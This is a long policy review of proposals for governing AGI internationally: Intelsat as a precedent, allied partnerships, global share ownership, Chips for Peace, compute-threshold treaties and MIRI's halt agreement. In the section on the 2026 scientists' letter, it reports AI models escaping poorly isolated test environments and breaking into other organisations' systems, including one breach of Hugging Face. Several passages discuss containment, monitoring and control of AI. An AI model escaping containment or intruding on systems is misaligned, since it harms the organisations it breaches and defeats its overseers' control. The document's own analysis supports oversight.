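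Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to develop a communications satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members invested money, paid for the capacity they used and shared the returns. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

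Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets and launches, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 points, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

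Intelsat's voting rule was more robust than the one in MacAskill's draft treaty. It required allied votes in addition to American ones for important decisions, so the United States could never pass one alone, however large its share became.

American control of Intelsat did not last. New agreements took effect in 1973, which capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier for members to set up separate systems. COMSAT had lost its role as manager by 1979. Regional satellite networks and then fibre-optic cables took much of the business, and member states privatised Intelsat in 2001. By then Intelsat had achieved what the American government wanted from it. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small.

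### Where satellites are a poor guide

The United States once gave its allies a real say over a valuable technology that it could have kept for itself. But it had practical reasons that would not apply to an American AGI. A global network needed ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each nation had one vote.

The allies have leverage over AI that they lacked over satellites, because the United States depends on ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories. Forethought expects this to make a joint project more attractive to the United States but also to slow negotiations, since partners with more power can hold out for better terms. It adds that the dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI. The allies therefore have reason to seek an agreement early,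 although the American government may see the least need for one then.

The plan to start with an interim treaty has a similar problem. In 1964 the Europeans accepted poor terms partly because everyone expected their position to improve by the next negotiation, and it did. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if the United States effectively controlled AGI by then, its partners might have no bargaining power left and would have to rely for protection on the clauses and devices already in place.

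Satellites were also easier to share than AGI would be. Armed forces kept separate systems for classified communications, but an AGI built for civilian use could also plan military operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Intelsat gave every member free access to its inventions and technical data, and it would be reckless to share model weights the same way. In replies to readers of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one of its authors suggests that members might share only some of the information, with the founders holding encrypted pieces of the weights. That would make the project safer, but members would lose free access to all the technology, which was one of the things that attracted the Europeans to Intelsat.

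Intelsat's members agreed not to set up regional networks, but none of them had a working one to close, whereas AI companies already own nearly all the relevant chips and sell frontier models to the public. Intelsat also never had to decide whether to stop a profitable project because it might kill everyone. Its success is therefore almost no evidence about how a joint board would behave in an intelligence explosion, though it is good evidence about sharing costs and votes.

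### An allied partnership without votes

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a similar coalition in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but he expects the allies to accept less formal power. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would bring together the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. It is the last of four institutions he describes, after domestic regulation, an international agency and an agreement on chips.

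Belfield's preferred model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, allies paid for different levels of access, and a private company, Lockheed Martin, did the main work with subcontractors from several countries. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs. He chose it over CERN because frontier AI has obvious military uses, which make it much harder to share with adversaries than a particle accelerator.

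Belfield ranks a private project, an American national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The ranks are his own judgements, and he says he is contributing to the debate, not settling it. They also don't show how large the differences are. A project that is slightly safer but almost impossible to create would get the same ranks as one that is much safer and only a little harder to create.

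Belfield argues that a coalition would make a surprise attack harder. A leader who controlled a national project could secretly decide to use advanced AI against a rival, but one who first had to persuade several allies and companies would struggle to keep the plan secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when each large training run would start and how much compute it would use. They could show some of that information to adversaries without revealing how the model worked.

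The partnership would grow in five steps:

1. The partners agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a data centre, train one frontier model and share access to it.
3. If that goes well, they repeat the process with larger investments, roughly every one or two years.
4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects.
5. They negotiate monitoring and reassurance with adversaries, who stay outside.

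The gradual start is an advantage over MAGIC, which needs a worldwide ban before its laboratory can work as intended. Governments could withdraw after the pilot without losing much. Belfield's proposal would also allow private frontier training to continue. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, which would pass them on to other users once it moved to the next generation. Outside companies could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

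This would slow competitors but might not stop them. A company could combine more of the older chips or find a better algorithm. Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal or large training runs stopped producing better models. China, which he would exclude, could use its own chips, and whether the partnership would reduce racing depends partly on how China would respond.

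Belfield thinks formal voting is unlikely. The US government would consult its partners and then decide, and they could object or leave. At first, leaving would be a serious threat because the partners supply money and essential equipment. The threat would weaken as the chips arrived in data centres, which Belfield expects to be on American soil and protected by American security agencies. An ally that left after the project had created AGI would withhold its future contributions but lose whatever influence it had over the system. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are meant for that situation, and Belfield's plan has no equivalent.

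### Shares instead of a treaty

Another way to give foreigners a stake is to sell them shares in the developer. Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more public companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares owned by investors around the world, including foreign governments. His main example is an American company. The rules might cap any one country's ownership at, say, 20%, and some classes of share could carry many more votes than others. The United States would keep the power to block unsafe products or halt development, but would promise not to seize the company.

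Bostrom describes this proposal as close to the status quo and is not strongly convinced of it. He wants people to compare it with more radical plans. He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several, so the proposal is mainly about ownership and could fit either side of the dispute. Governments that wanted a monopoly could license only one developer, direct subsidies and chips to it, and let it buy its competitors.

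Bostrom's case for wide ownership is partly about fairness. A project owned by the American state would exclude about 96% of the world's population, while anyone with savings could buy shares in a public company. He estimates that share ownership is slightly less unequal than control of an American project would be, even if every American had an equal say. Both distributions are extremely unequal, though, and the poorest people would own almost nothing under either.

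Bostrom objects that treaty-based projects would probably take too long. International organisations are often slow, and none ran a frontier AI project in 2025. Negotiators would have to invent an institution and persuade governments to fund it, while AI companies, stock markets and laws protecting foreign investors already exist. If AGI is only a few years away, an imperfect arrangement that can start now may do more good than a better one that arrives too late. He also doubts that a joint project could protect its secrets if its staff came from many countries.

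The history of Intelsat is a partial answer. Its members signed their first agreements two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the American government had held no talks with other countries before COMSAT existed. Forethought says this went quickly because the United States was in a hurry, it negotiated with a small group of allies outside the United Nations, and everyone left the hardest questions to a later agreement. MacAskill's project copies the small group and the interim treaty. It also avoids having to recruit from nearly 200 countries, since the founders with the closest access would already be allies.

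That answers the claim that treaties inevitably take decades, but the American administration had already decided in 1962 that it wanted an international system. The designers of a new treaty cannot reproduce that eagerness. MacAskill thinks American leaders would be most willing to share control of AGI if they believed an intelligence explosion was coming, but he considers it more likely that they will not believe this. His project would then have to appeal to them on ordinary grounds, such as sharing the cost. Bostrom notes that AI companies have so far raised enough money from private investors, which weakens even that appeal.

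Share ownership also raises a problem of control, because foreign investors would depend on American courts and on the US government's promise to respect their property, just when the company had become vital to national security. Bostrom suggests spreading the company's data centres across several countries. He also describes a safeguard in which a group of countries hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres keep running only while enough of them send regular approval. No country could stop the project alone, but two-thirds of them, for example, could. MacAskill's coalition could use the same design, which might worry the US government less than letting each founding member shut the project down alone.

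One reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that buying shares is an arbitrary way to choose who controls such a powerful technology, and that the company could become too strong for anyone to reform later. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, but the company's owners might not give up control when that period ends. Shareholders would also expect returns, so a monopoly company might choose not to pause for safety even though it could.

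Bostrom concedes one possible advantage of an intergovernmental project. China might be more willing to close its own AGI programmes for a joint organisation than for an American company, even one it could invest in on equal terms. In 2025 he thought either outcome was a remote possibility.

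## The case for several developers under compute limits and shared standards

MAGIC and MacAskill's coalition would both require companies and governments to give up work they already do. The alternative is to leave the work where it is and put every developer under common rules. Each state that joined would give up much less, because it would accept inspections and limits but keep its AI companies and chips. Nobody would have to settle in advance who should own superintelligence or how many votes each country should have. Even if the Chinese government would not close its programmes in return for a small stake in an American-led project, it might accept inspections if American companies had to accept the same ones.

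Licensing also gives developers less reason to cheat than a ban does. A company that wants to train a very large model can apply for a license, whereas under a ban it would have to train the model secretly. With licensing, it has reason to hide the training only if it expects a refusal or cannot wait for approval.

Rivals can also act as checks on one another. When five companies build similar models, a regulator can compare their safety practices. If one company claims that a test is impossible, the regulator can ask the other four whether they can run it. The overseers of a single developer would depend much more on its own account of its work.

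Several developers might defend the world against one another's failures. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks well-aligned AI could realistically be strong enough to help stop a dangerous system but not strong enough to prevent everyone else from building AI. Success would depend on whether defence is easier than attack, which the group says researchers have done little to find out.

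Finally, an inspection regime can start small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, was founded in 1957. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that it did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s. By 2024, 178 of the 193 UN members belonged to the IAEA. This history is encouraging about what governments will eventually accept, but thirteen years is a long time to wait for an agreed inspection model if AGI is near.

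### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) models its proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the international system for promoting nuclear energy and limiting nuclear weapons. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of an agreement, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

Under the first commitment, each member would hold frontier AI developers on its territory to common standards that deal only with catastrophic risks. Governments would find these developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. Developers would test models for specific dangerous capabilities before releasing them. If a model had any, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. O'Keefe expects that technical safeguards and ordinary policing would often be enough.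 Each country could regulate all other models as it liked.

Tests before release still come after training, when a thief may already have copied the model, so the MAGIC paper's objection applies to this part of the plan. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows what all the standards should contain, because some safety problems remain unsolved.

Under the second commitment, the countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. They might offer cash, computing capacity, cheap access to models or help adapting them to local needs. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead the design of these programmes, partly because many poorer countries feel that similar promises about nuclear energy fell short and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Sharing chips or model weights carries a risk, because a state could leave the agreement and keep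 them. Remote access to a model is safer because the supplier can cut it off, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier.

The third commitment is to deny dangerous AI to states that would undercut the other two. Members would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips, and might extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe compares the early stage of this arrangement to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. He adds that smaller members might want formal procedures to restrain the more powerful ones.

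The commitments depend on one another. Safety rules burden members, and the shared benefits compensate them. Denying chips to outsiders stops them from using laxer rules to attract AI companies. The threat is credible because, by O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

O'Keefe does not expect states to let an international body regulate their companies directly, so under this proposal a central organisation would publish standards and members would put them into national law. Its experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to find breaches. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

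Expulsion would hurt a country that imports all its chips, but it would be a weaker threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, and other allies could withhold components, but they would be confronting the country that led the agreement and defends many of them.

O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so controls on them cost more. Inspectors would need new methods, and nuclear inspectors took decades to develop theirs. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that saw its leading company as a military asset might regulate it leniently, and a government that built frontier AI itself would be even harder to restrain.

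### An inspectorate and an agreement on chips

Before his proposed allied partnership, Belfield would set up institutions that leave frontier training with private companies. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor domestic regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to take part.

Like the IAEA, the agency would mainly develop safety standards, check that members followed them, and promote research and access to the technology. It would grow out of the existing safety institutes and AI summits, first by comparing test results and later by auditing data centres. Belfield distinguishes it from the International AI Organisation proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, which would certify whole countries the way aviation authorities do. His agency would inspect companies and their computing clusters directly, so it would rely less on what governments report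 about their own firms.

The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by returning to compliance. The threat of losing access would remain effective because chips become outdated within years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. Belfield cites an estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so the controls would affect few buyers.

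He thinks a basic registry could work with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique identity, and whoever held it last would be responsible if it disappeared. Auditors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a company had secretly diverted 1% of its 100,000 chips, an auditor who tried to locate 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

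How much such a loss matters depends on the compute threshold. If the 1,000 missing chips were H100s running at 40% of capacity, they would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the level at which Belfield's regime would begin, but only a month to reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24. An audit that is good enough for Belfield's threshold would therefore be much too loose for MAGIC's.

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that states do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on the dangers of nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that safety tests will supply evidence about the dangers, that frontier training needs enormous physical facilities, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The point about facilities holds for training but not for a finished model, which anyone with the weights can copy.

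He concedes that countries might resent the agreement, as many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing the world into those that may have a technology and those that may not. His bargain is fairer in one respect, because any state could buy frontier chips if it regulated their use properly, whereas the nuclear treaty recognises only five states that may keep nuclear weapons. But the suppliers would decide who qualified, and Gulf states that import many chips might object to waiting for their approval.

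Belfield wrote in September 2024, when an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed one of the domestic regimes the agency was supposed to build on.

### A treaty without an exempt laboratory

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaties and institutions that researchers had proposed since 2023. Nearly all rely on compute thresholds, but the proposed levels vary widely. The lowest is 10^21 FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Others suggest 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25, while the American executive order used 10^26. By Belfield's figures, a threshold of 10^21 would have covered GPT-2, a model from 2019, while 10^26 would have missed GPT-4.

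Several of the draft treaties set a compute threshold but allow a joint laboratory to exceed it. Tolga Bilge's, for example, reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory, which may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject such exemptions. Their treaty would apply the same rules to public and private developers, and ideally to military projects.

National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it. Any developer above it would face audits of its models, information security and risk management. The institutes, or other public bodies, would test the models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could do the other two audits. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development stopped. The treaty would be effective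 only if both the United States and China joined.

The hardest question is who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could do more with the model's help. *Taking control* instead puts the burden of proof on developers.

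If regulators have to prove danger, training will continue while the evidence is unclear, but requiring developers to prove safety may amount to a halt treaty, as MAGIC might. The review leaves room for both approaches. Developers would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable, and the institutes might require a "safety case", a structured argument that the developer has kept the risk below an agreed level. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed making the burden of proof depend on the model's abilities, with limited testing below an early-warning level and a high-confidence safety case above it. That is sensible if evaluators can tell when a model reaches the warning level, but the British safety institute has cautioned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

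### One training run under these rules

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a model on 100,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of capacity for 87 days, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold Belfield uses. The rules here combine his proposals with those in the review, and no country enforces all of them.

When the company orders the chips, NVIDIA confirms that the buyer's country complies with the agency's standards and records the sale in the registry. When the chips reach the data centre, its owner reports them to the government, and auditors later look for a random sample of them. If the company rents chips from a cloud provider instead, the provider has to identify the customer and determine how much compute it uses.

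Before training, the company tells the regulator how large the run will be, what the model will probably be able to do, and how the company will test it and protect the weights. In the regime's early years the regulator might only comment on these plans, but later the company would need its approval. A strict regulator might have to refuse many applications for inadequate security alone. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should generally stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

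During the run, the data centre reports how its chips are being used without revealing details of the model. The regulator can also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a slow reply suggests the chip is busy with undeclared work. Evaluators from the safety institute test the model at agreed intervals. If they find on day 40 that it gives novices serious help with making a pathogen, the institute declares the risk unacceptable and the government orders the company to stop. If the company refuses, the government can order the data centre to cut off its access.

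If the run finishes, the company needs permission to release the model. The regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. After release, officials watch for uses and abilities that the tests missed.

The rule about release would not prevent the company from using the model internally while it waited. That might be the most dangerous use, because a model that could do AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if the public had no access to it. Regulators would therefore need to approve internal use as well as release, and to test the model's ability to do AI research before the company used it.

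Enforcement would also depend on the company's own government. Leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day at a rental price of $2 an hour each, and a foreign competitor might be gaining ground. If the government ignored the institute's warning, other members could stop selling it chips, but this would mainly affect the next generation of models and have little effect on the 100,000 chips already in the data centre. A government that expected to reach AGI with the chips it already had might accept the penalty.

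### Standards without a cap

A safety-standards agreement, which puts no cap on what developers may build, asks for less than any of these plans.

Scientists have repeatedly called for standards like these. In 2024 a group proposed an international body to ensure that states adopted model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger action (Fortune, 2024). A year later, more than 200 signatories called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 which dangerous uses and behaviours to prohibit, with a binding treaty as a possible later step (eWeek, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*).

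The idea has support in the industry too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that the American government would help to launch. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Rivals will more readily support shared protocols than a merger, since each can expect to stay in business.

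#### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower request for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and register serious security incidents. Developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories want organisations to adopt strict containment at once, while governments work on a formal regime.

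The letter followed several cases in which models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reported that developers would have to notify the proposed regulator of every containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public.

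The letter is not binding. The proposed body would collect reports, but its power to inspect a laboratory or punish one that concealed an escape would depend on the law or treaty that created it. Even so, a register could be useful quite soon. A company that learns how a competitor's model escaped can fix the same fault in its own systems, and at present the competitor has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Because the benefit comes from studying past accidents, a register would be of no use after one that nobody could recover from.

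Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to bad engineering and does not see them as signs of an existential risk. His view is a reason to doubt the larger fears behind the letter, but it hardly weakens the case for containment standards, which are meant to prevent bad engineering. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more ambitious "technology stability board", which would also regulate how companies evaluate and release models.

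#### The White House accord

Two weeks before the letter, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to keep the models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, then an outside auditor or evaluator does. An independent board committee receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

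The audits could improve safety inside the companies, especially if auditors report to directors who can overrule the managers. The companies will develop the standards together at regular meetings. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and a company under commercial pressure might look for a lenient auditor. The accord contains no penalty for a breach. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face complaints that it had misled investors, but otherwise it would mainly damage its reputation.

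#### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from August 2026.

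The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so the Union can influence developers elsewhere without a treaty. But a company can escape much of this pressure by keeping a model out of Europe, and the Commission cannot shut down a data centre in Texas. The Act also excludes AI made solely for military or national security use, and mostly does not cover models that foreign companies use only for their own research. According to CNA, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That may be true of products on the European market, but it is much less convincing for a model that escapes from a foreign laboratory before it is offered for sale.

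#### Cooperation among safety institutes

The national AI safety institutes have the technical staff that an international regime would need. In 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU agreed to form a network of these institutes. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, which showed that public bodies from two countries can examine a private company's model together.

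The network has no power over developers. Its members share methods and results, and a company or government that stopped cooperating would face no penalty. The American government blocked domestic companies from giving the British institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to CNA. Scholefield and colleagues envision an institute that could order a pause, but one that needs a foreign government's permission to see a model is far from having that power.

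The review adds that security rules may allow only the home country's institute to examine a model closely, so the others would have to accept its results. Allies might agree to that, but the United States and China would find it harder. China had no official national institute when the review came out, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

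### Regulating a race without ending it

Developers under any of these arrangements would keep competing. Each would want to finish its audits first, and each state would still want its own companies to lead. Scher and colleagues instead propose halting dangerous advances for everyone while letting people use current AI systems that are safe.

Defenders of regulation can reply that a rule that binds every developer removes competition over whatever it covers. If a regulator requires six months of testing from two rivals, neither falls behind the other by testing, and they can still compete on price and usefulness. But competition still discourages precautions that the rule doesn't require. If the rule requires two months of testing when six are necessary, both developers will probably stop at two. Regulators would therefore have to set the right standard before the systems exist, on the advice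 of the companies that want to build them.

The power to pause could turn the treaty into a halt treaty once the evidence justified one. If every safety institute used the same tests, governments would stop the first model that proved too dangerous, and would stop its rivals' models when they reached the same level. Developers would then race up to that level but not beyond it. Many people who doubt that AI is dangerous today could accept such a treaty. But it would require tests that detected the danger early enough, and institutes that were equally strict with their own countries' companies. The first developer to reach the limit would also have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

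None of this restrains a country outside the agreement. O'Keefe's plan starts with the United States and its allies and leaves open whether China should join. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. A version without China is easier to start, but it doesn't end the race between the two leading AI powers. Denying chips to China might give the allies a large enough lead to be more careful, if they used it that way. It also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe accepts that if China succeeded, his agreement would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

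## The case for a treaty that stops every developer

Even a compute agreement that included China would let licensed companies in both countries keep working towards superintelligence. Supporters of a halt treaty think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. If they are right, inspecting the companies or moving the work to an international laboratory would not help much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against a joint laboratory in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an international team of alchemists could not turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist could. Like Hausenloy and colleagues, they think a joint laboratory would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time. But they think that once the ban exists, the laboratory would mainly be one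 remaining place where the disaster could happen.

The alchemy analogy implies more than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Alchemy could never have worked, but they want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and suggest enhancing human intelligence first. If the problem is solvable, a laboratory with no rivals and no deadline, as MAGIC is meant to be, might help solve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the laboratory would wait, because its managers would have to spend decades refusing thousands of proposals from scientists promising wealth and a cure for cancer. They point to Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a safety test in 1986 after attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and to the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after three delays in quick succession. These cases cannot show how often officials give in, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them for ending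 badly. Frances Kelsey of the American drug regulator did not give in when, in 1960 and 1961, she repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. But her agency was not developing the drug, whereas MAGIC would be judging its own research, and one wrong approval might cause a catastrophe.

MacAskill's coalition would build AGI quickly and then pause while AI systems did much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues grant that a plan like this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI systems might not solve the safety problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe that the systems doing the research were already aligned or firmly controlled. Much therefore depends on whether an AI can be capable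 enough to do the hard parts of safety research and still weak enough to control. If it can, halting development at today's level would mean giving up a very useful research tool.

They object to licensing, as Hausenloy and colleagues object to testing finished models, because regulators might act too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

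### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and MIRI's *Summary* says they might remain the only members. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states could join and make suggestions, but only council members would vote.

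MacAskill would give the United States a majority of the votes in his coalition. Under this agreement, China would have an equal veto, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
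| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running models that already exist | Allowed |
| Keeping AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

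A company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would first report its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to give written permission. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's consent to train a model much smaller than many already on the market.

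The limit of 16 chips is meant to spare hobbyists while making secret training very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that they would need 730 days to reach 10^24. At the chip speed used earlier for MAGIC, reaching 10^24 would take almost five years. Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

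MIRI would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it. So MIRI chose to limit the FLOP used in training, and set the limit well below the frontier, where a training run costs about a million dollars. The limit would also ban models that MIRI considered tolerable, since it did not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe it fears. MIRI compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver should brake hard because they don't know how far away the cliff is.

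The comparison supports stopping early, but it cannot show that 10^24 is low enough. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the agreement starts. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP would not be enough with algorithms developed illegally later. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, so without the restrictions on research, a tenfold margin would last only about two years.

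Letting people run existing models is also risky if those models can speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of this, but the rapid progress that Kinniment and colleagues reported suggests that this may change. A halt that began after AI systems gained this ability would have to restrict their use as well as their training.

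Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
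3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using the solutions they have found.

Supporters of O'Keefe's or Belfield's plans could accept much of the first three stages, so governments could start without first choosing between a halt and regulation.

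### From MAGIC to prohibition

Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal but has since moved towards the other side of this dispute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turns the proposal's ban into a draft treaty. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and ban AGI and superintelligence however little compute was used to build them. The treaty is stricter than MIRI's agreement in one respect, because it bans possession and use as well as development, so it would have been illegal to use GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

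In the introduction, Miotti calls MAGIC a promising proposal, but the treaty's articles do not exempt a laboratory from the cap. They commit states to negotiating an agency that would enforce the cap and research how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so it would be judging its own research. The articles leave open whether the agency could exceed the cap before lifting it.

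By September 2026 prohibition had become Miotti's main demand. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. His organisation, ControlAI, has given congressional offices of both parties a draft bill that would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and competitiveness. Later that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) again called on governments to act before another "warning shot".

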